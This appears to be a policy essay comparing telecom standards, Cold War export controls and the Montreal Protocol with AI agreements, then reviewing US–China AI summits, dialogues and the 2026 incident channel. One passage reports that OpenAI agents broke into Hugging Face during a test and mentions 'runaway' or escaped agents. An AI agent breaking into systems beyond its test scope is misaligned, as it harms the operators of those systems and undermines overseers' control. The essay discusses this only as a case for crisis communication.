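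Third-generation (3G) mobile networks brought faster internet access to phones in the 2000s. Most of the world used one of two Western standards, while the Chinese government supported a third, TD-SCDMA. A Chinese standard seemed likely to help local manufacturers and reduce the royalties they paid to foreign companies. In January 2006 the government officially backed TD-SCDMA and announced that a network would be ready before the 2008 Olympics, according to *China salutes TD-SCDMA wireless standard* (2006).

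When China issued 3G licences in 2009, it assigned its own standard, TD-SCDMA, to China Mobile, its largest operator, and the Western standards to the other two. GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile industry's trade association, reported that China Mobile then took 14 quarters to move 10% of its older connections to 3G. The standard was only one possible cause, but having few foreign users made it less attractive to phone manufacturers. China's market was large enough to sustain the standard, but not to make other countries adopt it.

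For the fourth generation, China gained influence over the shared standard, LTE, instead of trying to replace it. LTE came in two variants, and China promoted the one called TD-LTE. GSMA Intelligence describes them as two versions of essentially the same standard, and chipmakers could support both on one chip. GSMA Intelligence expected China Mobile to reach the 10% mark in about half the time it had needed for 3G. Nakagawa stresses that TD-LTE was not isolated as TD-SCDMA had been, because foreign operators that used the other variant could add TD-LTE when they needed more capacity.

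Companies from China, Europe, the United States, Japan and South Korea then developed the fifth generation, 5G, together. In 2016 they disagreed about how phones and networks should correct errors in transmission. They chose one method for data, which the American company Qualcomm favoured, and another for control signals, which the Chinese company Huawei favoured. This resembles the coordination game between standards A and B, except that the companies could divide the standard and give each side some of what it wanted.

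Governments were less willing to share the equipment. Australia kept Huawei out of its 5G networks in 2018, fearing that the Chinese government could order the company to spy or disrupt service. The United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, and Britain decided in 2020 to remove its equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. These countries still used the standard Huawei had helped to write. Huawei could charge for its patents in phones sold there, and in 2021 it set a maximum royalty of $2.50 per 5G phone.

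The American restrictions nearly disrupted the work on standards as well. Some American engineers stopped taking part in technical discussions with Huawei because they feared that sharing information would be illegal. The US government worried that this would give Huawei more influence, and in June 2020 it allowed American companies to share technology with Huawei for setting standards.

A company can test for itself whether its equipment meets a public standard, so it doesn't need to trust the engineers who proposed the standard. But a government that buys a foreign network has to trust the supplier for years, because a software update could change how the equipment behaves. Similarly, the United States and China could share a test for AI models while each banned the other's models from its power grid, so a shared test would be weak evidence that the two were becoming less hostile.

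### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep useful military technology from the Soviet Union and its partners. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 analysis from the US Office of Technology Assessment, explains that CoCom was informal. Members agreed on lists of restricted goods, and each enforced the lists through its own laws. A government that wanted to allow a restricted sale had to ask the others for an exception, and any one of them could block it.

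CoCom's members shared an enemy, but each was tempted to free ride because the selling country kept the whole profit from a sale while all the allies shared the loss of security. American aid to Western Europe made cooperation more attractive in the early years, but commercial interests soon divided the allies. In 1957 Britain openly abandoned the stricter rules that CoCom had applied to China during the Korean War, and other members followed.

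Some companies secretly broke the rules. *The Return of Export Controls* (Bown, 2023) describes the best-known case, in which Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg helped the Soviet Union obtain quieter submarine propellers, making its submarines harder for the US Navy to track. On 1 July 1987, nine members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and some politicians wanted to ban all imports from the two companies. The law that President Reagan signed in August 1988 imposed much weaker penalties.

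The machines that Toshiba's subsidiary sold were worth about $17 million, far less than it would cost the United States and its allies to regain their lead in submarine detection. But the company's profit did not depend on that cost. Wrubel's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (1989) treats the case as evidence of CoCom's shortcomings. An agreement between governments can fail in this way even if none of them decides to break it, because each has to watch its own exporters. An agreement on AI chips would have the same weakness, because smugglers can resell the chips at a high price.

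CoCom's restrictions on trade with the Soviet bloc were fairly cheap because the bloc traded little with the West. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* points out that China is far more integrated into the world economy, and argues that the United States needs a new CoCom because unilateral controls won't be enough. That integration would also make a new CoCom harder to form, because allies would have to give up more sales than in the Cold War and might lose other Chinese business if Beijing retaliated.

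The allies dissolved CoCom in 1994, after the Cold War ended. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and now has 42 members, including Russia but not China. It covers conventional weapons and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and does not target any particular country. Members decide by consensus which goods belong on its lists, but each decides for itself whether to license a sale. They tell each other about some of the exports they refuse, but none can veto another member's sale.

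Consensus becomes harder as a group grows. Suppose each member is 95% likely to accept a proposed control and decides independently. The chance that everyone accepts is about 42% with 17 members, the number CoCom had at the end, and about 12% with 42, the number in the Wassenaar Arrangement. In practice the odds are worse, because a proposed control may target one of the members. Russia belongs to Wassenaar, and since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, its membership has made new controls much harder to agree on.

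The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* adds that American policymakers have increasingly treated economic strength as part of national security. This may make allies suspect that a proposed control would protect American companies as well as the alliance. The United States and some of its partners now avoid the need for consensus by adopting similar national controls outside Wassenaar, as they did in 2024 for quantum computers and some chipmaking tools. These controls are faster to introduce, but any country that doesn't take part can still sell the restricted goods.

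### Which AI agreements are similar

A channel for reporting AI incidents would be most like the telegraph union, because both sides would gain from a common format for warnings. Rules that let AI agents identify themselves to foreign computers would bring similar benefits. If the telegraph is a guide, such arrangements could outlast a war, but governments might stop using them in a crisis, when a warning could matter most.

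Common safety tests would be more like mobile standards. The history of 3G suggests that China would rather help write an international test than rely for long on one that few others accept. It also suggests that a test with separate parts would be easier to negotiate, since each country could get some of its own methods adopted. But a developer might have to delay or change a model that failed a safety test, whereas nobody had to build a weaker phone to comply with a common standard.

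The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging precedent for actual limits on AI, especially on a narrow class of dangerous systems. If developers could replace one risky training method with a safer one that worked almost as well, a few companies could switch first, richer countries could help others pay to switch, and members could refuse to buy systems from non-members that still used the old method. The comparison is much weaker for a halt to superintelligence, because nobody has a safe substitute for it.

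Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains, has more in common with CoCom. Its members may gain from joint export controls, but they would be using those controls to compete with China, not to end the competition. Wassenaar is the more relevant warning for the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, because the United States and China could each block decisions by the treaty's council, as Russia can in Wassenaar.

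None of these agreements required rivals to give up a technology they thought could decide a war. The telegraph was valuable to armies, but the union let governments use it as they liked. CFCs gave no country a military advantage worth keeping. CoCom's members denied advanced technology to their enemies while continuing to use it themselves. The Montreal Protocol would become a better guide to limits on superintelligence if governments concluded that building it would harm them even if their rivals did not build it. Each would then have a reason to stop without waiting for the others, as the United States had with CFCs.

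## What governments have agreed on AI since 2023

Governments have signed many documents about AI since 2023, but none requires the United States or China to limit the systems it develops. Most are statements of shared concern or promises to keep talking. Several of the best-known points from the 2026 US–China talks don't appear in any joint text, and the only evidence for them is what American officials said afterwards.

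### Summits, a treaty and the United Nations

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out when a model's risks become severe. China took part but did not sign. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a certain level. This was the closest any summit came to limiting development, but each company set its own level.

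About 60 countries, including China, signed the statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government thought the text was too vague about global governance and paid too little attention to national security. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A year later in New Delhi, the United States, China and more than 80 other governments and organisations endorsed a declaration, but it left all cooperation voluntary.

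The United States lost almost nothing by refusing to sign the Paris statement. The signatories had no shared test results or market access to offer, so there was no network effect to make signing more valuable as more countries joined.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty takes effect once five states have ratified it. It excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, so it would hardly affect an arms race even if every country joined.

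In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence and makes no rules, but the United States still voted against appointing its members in February 2026. The dialogue first met in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Fact Sheet for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) lists the dialogue's four themes as safety, the opportunities and effects of AI, the gaps between countries, and human rights. Chatham House, a British think tank, warned in June 2026 that the UN's habit of deciding by consensus could limit any result to what the least willing member would accept.

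Agreements on military AI have lost support among the great powers. The United States launched a declaration on responsible military use of AI in 2023. About 60 states have endorsed it, but China has not. At a conference in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

| Agreement | Who joined | United States | China | Legal force |
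|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US declaration on military AI, 2023** | About 60 states | Yes | No | None |
| **Bletchley Declaration, 2023** | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | None |
| **Seoul ministerial statement, 2024** | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | None |
| **Council of Europe convention, 2024** | Britain, the EU, Canada, Japan and others have signed | Signed, but has not ratified | No | Binds states that ratify it, once five have |
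| **Paris statement, 2025** | About 60 countries | No | Yes | None |
| **UN panel and dialogue, 2025** | Open to all UN members | Voted against the panel's membership | Wants the UN to be the main channel | Cannot make binding rules |
| **New Delhi declaration, 2026** | More than 80 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | None |
| **A Coruña declaration, 2026** | 35 countries | No | No | None |

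### Geneva and Lima in 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their officials should discuss AI, and the officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Both sides wanted to continue, but their next formal dialogue on AI came more than two years later.

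When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included this in its written account of the meeting. The statement has no legal force, and neither side can check that the other is complying. Checking may not matter much, however, because a president has good reasons not to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, whatever the other country does.

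### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

China announced a new AI dialogue with the United States after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The first session took place in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the two governments placed the dialogue within their existing trade talks, so the lead trade negotiators, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, also lead the AI talks.

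Both governments then published the result. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives almost the same terms. AI is seventh of the eight outcomes on China's official list. The two armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication soon, separate from the AI channel.

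The White House announced that both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese government's announcements still used "artificial intelligence", then and after the next summit in November.

Neither text defines an incident. It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether "incident" covered a stolen model, a break-in that used AI, or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. By mid-November the governments had not announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*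 (2026).

Bessent wanted the United States and China to agree on the main risks, including runaway AI agents and attacks by non-state groups, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. If they had broken into a Chinese power company instead, China's government might have thought the United States was attacking it.

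A phone call might not be enough to reassure the Chinese government. Suppose it thinks there is a 40% chance that the break-in is deliberate. Retaliating against an accident would do it 10 units of harm, while ignoring a real attack would do it 20. The expected harm is 6 units if it retaliates and 8 if it waits, so it retaliates.

Suppose American officials call to say that the agent escaped by accident. If they would always call after an accident, and would say the same half the time after a real attack, the chance that it was an attack falls to 25%. The expected loss is then 5 from waiting and 7.5 from retaliating, so the Chinese government waits. But if an attacker would always claim that it was an accident, the call doesn't change the chance that it was an attack.

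The channel would therefore work better if the caller could prove its account, perhaps with records of what the agent did. Those records might also reveal how the company built and tested the agent, so the two governments could agree in advance which ones to share.

China's broader aims are also unclear. On 28 September a foreign reporter suggested that the new arrangement reflected the American preference for narrow talks on safety and warnings, while China had favoured wider cooperation that included ethical rules. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. An analyst at Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, writes that China has not published a clear agenda for the dialogue, so the United States has shaped many of the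 proposed topics.

### What American officials reported from Shenzhen

On 10 November, shortly before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. He did not say that China had agreed to do so.

Xi and Trump met on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in China's Global Times, reports that Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control, without mentioning the armed forces.

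The wording leaves much open. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or whether someone would have to approve each strike. An officer who authorised a swarm of a thousand drones in the morning and then let them choose their own targets all day would meet the first requirement but not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

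Trump went further than Bessent, telling reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because super intelligence "may be too super". He did not explain what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

| Point | In an American text | In a Chinese text | Other evidence |
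|---|---|---|---|
| **Human control over the use of nuclear weapons, 2024** | Yes | Yes | |
| **AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026** | Yes | Yes | |
| **Exchange of testing practices, November 2026** | As Bessent's expectation, in prepared remarks | No | |
| **Human involvement in major military operations, November 2026** | No | Only a general call for human control of AI | Bessent's interview |
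| **Joint guardrails, November 2026** | No | No | Trump's remarks to reporters |

The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is firmer than the 2026 understanding, though it covers fewer decisions. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, since leaders often agree on a principle before their officials write it down. But the understanding appears only in an American television interview, so Chinese commanders have no written rule to follow, and China's government could later say it agreed to something narrower.

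The two sides scheduled another session of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Argumenty i Fakty, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). Any agreement there on AI will probably be between the two presidents, not the whole G20, because the United States has asked the group not to govern AI. The United States had also stripped down the summit's agenda by July (Patrick, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, 2026).

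### The refusal to slow down

Neither government has accepted a limit on how fast its companies develop AI. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Trump refused. At the Shenzhen summit he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, and anything that would "control or stifle" it. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, had already warned that talks with other countries must not "drift toward global governance".

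Bessent blamed OpenAI's managers for the Hugging Face attack and left the decision to slow research to the companies, saying they could do so whenever they liked. Any one company can, but he ignored the prisoner's dilemma between them.

China's refusal is less explicit. The *Global Times* attacked Amodei's proposal, and the Chinese accounts of the September and November summits mention no limit on development. But Xi has asked for more cooperation on safety than Trump has (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). China risks little by asking for global rules while the United States is certain to reject them, so Xi's requests don't show that China would accept a cap on its own companies.

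Chatham House offers a reason for each refusal. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself, so it gains little by accepting limits from abroad. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its companies' models and training methods. The American reason seems weaker, because domestic rules can't restrain Chinese companies, and American officials say Chinese models are already being used in cyberattacks.

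### Whether the channel is a first step

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A Chinese expert quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China also calls a sweeping framework unrealistic. She recommends narrow steps where the two countries' interests overlap, including joint exercises, exchanges on how to test models, and ways to communicate about incidents.

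Samm Sacks of the think tank New America expects limited results from the channel but sees a way to share observations and monitor incidents as an important starting point, according to ThePrint. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, calls a hotline "a step in the right direction" because neither government has a clear way to assure the other that an AI break-in was not an attack.

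These opinions are compatible, because a channel can prevent a misunderstanding even if no treaty follows, and Sacks and LaRoche don't claim that one will. It is harder to say whether regular contact makes limits more likely. Brookings suggests that technical experts first exchange research on risks, without bargaining, and discuss red lines only after building a minimum of trust. It also suggests keeping talks on export controls separate, but the two governments have put the AI dialogue inside their trade talks.

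Cooperation may not require trust. According to Brookings (2026), a long series of unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts survived periods of high tension because both sides wanted to avoid accidental escalation. But this shared interest supports warnings and explanations more than limits on AI. Each government wants to know when a break-in was an accident, even if it also hopes to build the more powerful model.

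Both sides praised the Geneva talks and then let the dialogue lapse, which is a reason for caution. A rehearsal, named officials on each side and a list of incidents that require a warning would be better evidence of progress than another friendly summit. If the channel worked during a real accident, each government would also have some evidence of how the other behaves under pressure.

### The games behind the agreements

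The agreements on AI mostly avoid situations in which a country could gain much by cheating.

| Agreement | Closest game | What a party could gain by breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| **Summit declarations** | Hardly a game, because signing requires so little | Almost nothing |
| **Common tests, if the two sides exchange methods** | Coordination game | Little, unless a bad result delays a model |
| **Incident channel** | Repeated prisoner's dilemma with small stakes | It avoids embarrassment by hiding an accident |
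| **Human control of nuclear weapons** | None of the four, because restraint is probably best whatever the rival does | Probably nothing worth the danger |
| **Human involvement in major military operations** | Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma | Faster decisions in battle |
| **A slowdown, which both refused** | Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma | A possible lead in AI |

The understanding on military operations is the only one of these agreements that could require much restraint. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an enemy does. If a machine can approve an attack in two seconds and a person needs two minutes, an army that keeps the person could lose its missiles before it fires them. Both countries might prefer to keep people involved, but each would need to believe the other was doing the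 same. Neither can easily see inside the other's command centres, and nobody has proposed a way to check.

This record fits the race view's main prediction, because neither rival has limited the development of AI. But it doesn't test the claim that rivals would cheat on such a limit, since they have never agreed on one. Supporters of arms control can cite the nuclear statement as proof that the two governments can agree to keep AI out of some military decisions. The statement is weak support for a treaty on superintelligence, which would require both governments to give up something they want.

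The two governments have agreed in writing to share warnings and discuss common risks. The more hopeful view of interdependence explains this better, since it holds that countries connected by the same networks will cooperate in this way. It explains the summit declarations less well, because they don't offer the benefits that would keep a country from leaving.

Rivalry over chips and partners explains much of what happened around the talks. The United States restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China founded its own AI organisation in July. But the two governments also set up a dialogue, so the division into blocs hasn't ended direct cooperation.

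### Why the two sides agreed when they did

Incidents explain the content of the September agreement better than its date. The Hugging Face attack showed both governments clearly what a channel could be for. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told ThePrint that both wanted to be able to manage a cross-border crisis. But China had announced the dialogue in May, two months before the attack. Incidents may also have influenced Trump's talk of guardrails in November, because he was under pressure over technology outages at home and had replaced the White House cyber director.

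The incidents of 2026 partly support Chatham House's prediction that serious cooperation on AI will come only after a crisis. They were small compared with the Cuban Missile Crisis, and they led to a line of communication but no limits.

*Parity* explains very little. Chan argues that Trump feels free to discuss AI because he is confident the United States is ahead. The American and Chinese nuclear arsenals were also very unequal when Biden and Xi made their statement in 2024. If the two countries are equally vulnerable to a runaway agent, they already were before 2026.

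Dependence is a more convincing explanation, since chips and rare earths give each government a reason to stay on good terms with the other. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argues that Beijing needs to stop a spiral of new export controls and that "Trump is Xi's best option". Talks on AI are a fairly easy way to show that relations are improving, and the officials who lead them also manage the trade truce. But dependence doesn't explain why Trump and Xi reached no AI agreement when they settled that truce in October 2025.

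Every step the United States and China have taken together on AI since 2023 came at or after a meeting of their presidents and as a result of it, and the leaders' own politics best explain the timing. Trump and Xi were due to meet four times in 2026, and both wanted something to announce each time. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs. That made a new AI dialogue and channel more useful as results to announce. Summits that had little to do with AI gave officials a deadline for finishing modest agreements on it.

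The arrangement could end quickly because it depends on two leaders and a trade truce. The truce expires in January, and the two governments were already accusing each other of mistreating foreign companies before the Miami summit, according to Sky News Arabia. If the trade war resumes, Bessent and He will have to decide whether to keep discussing AI while their countries cut off each other's supplies.
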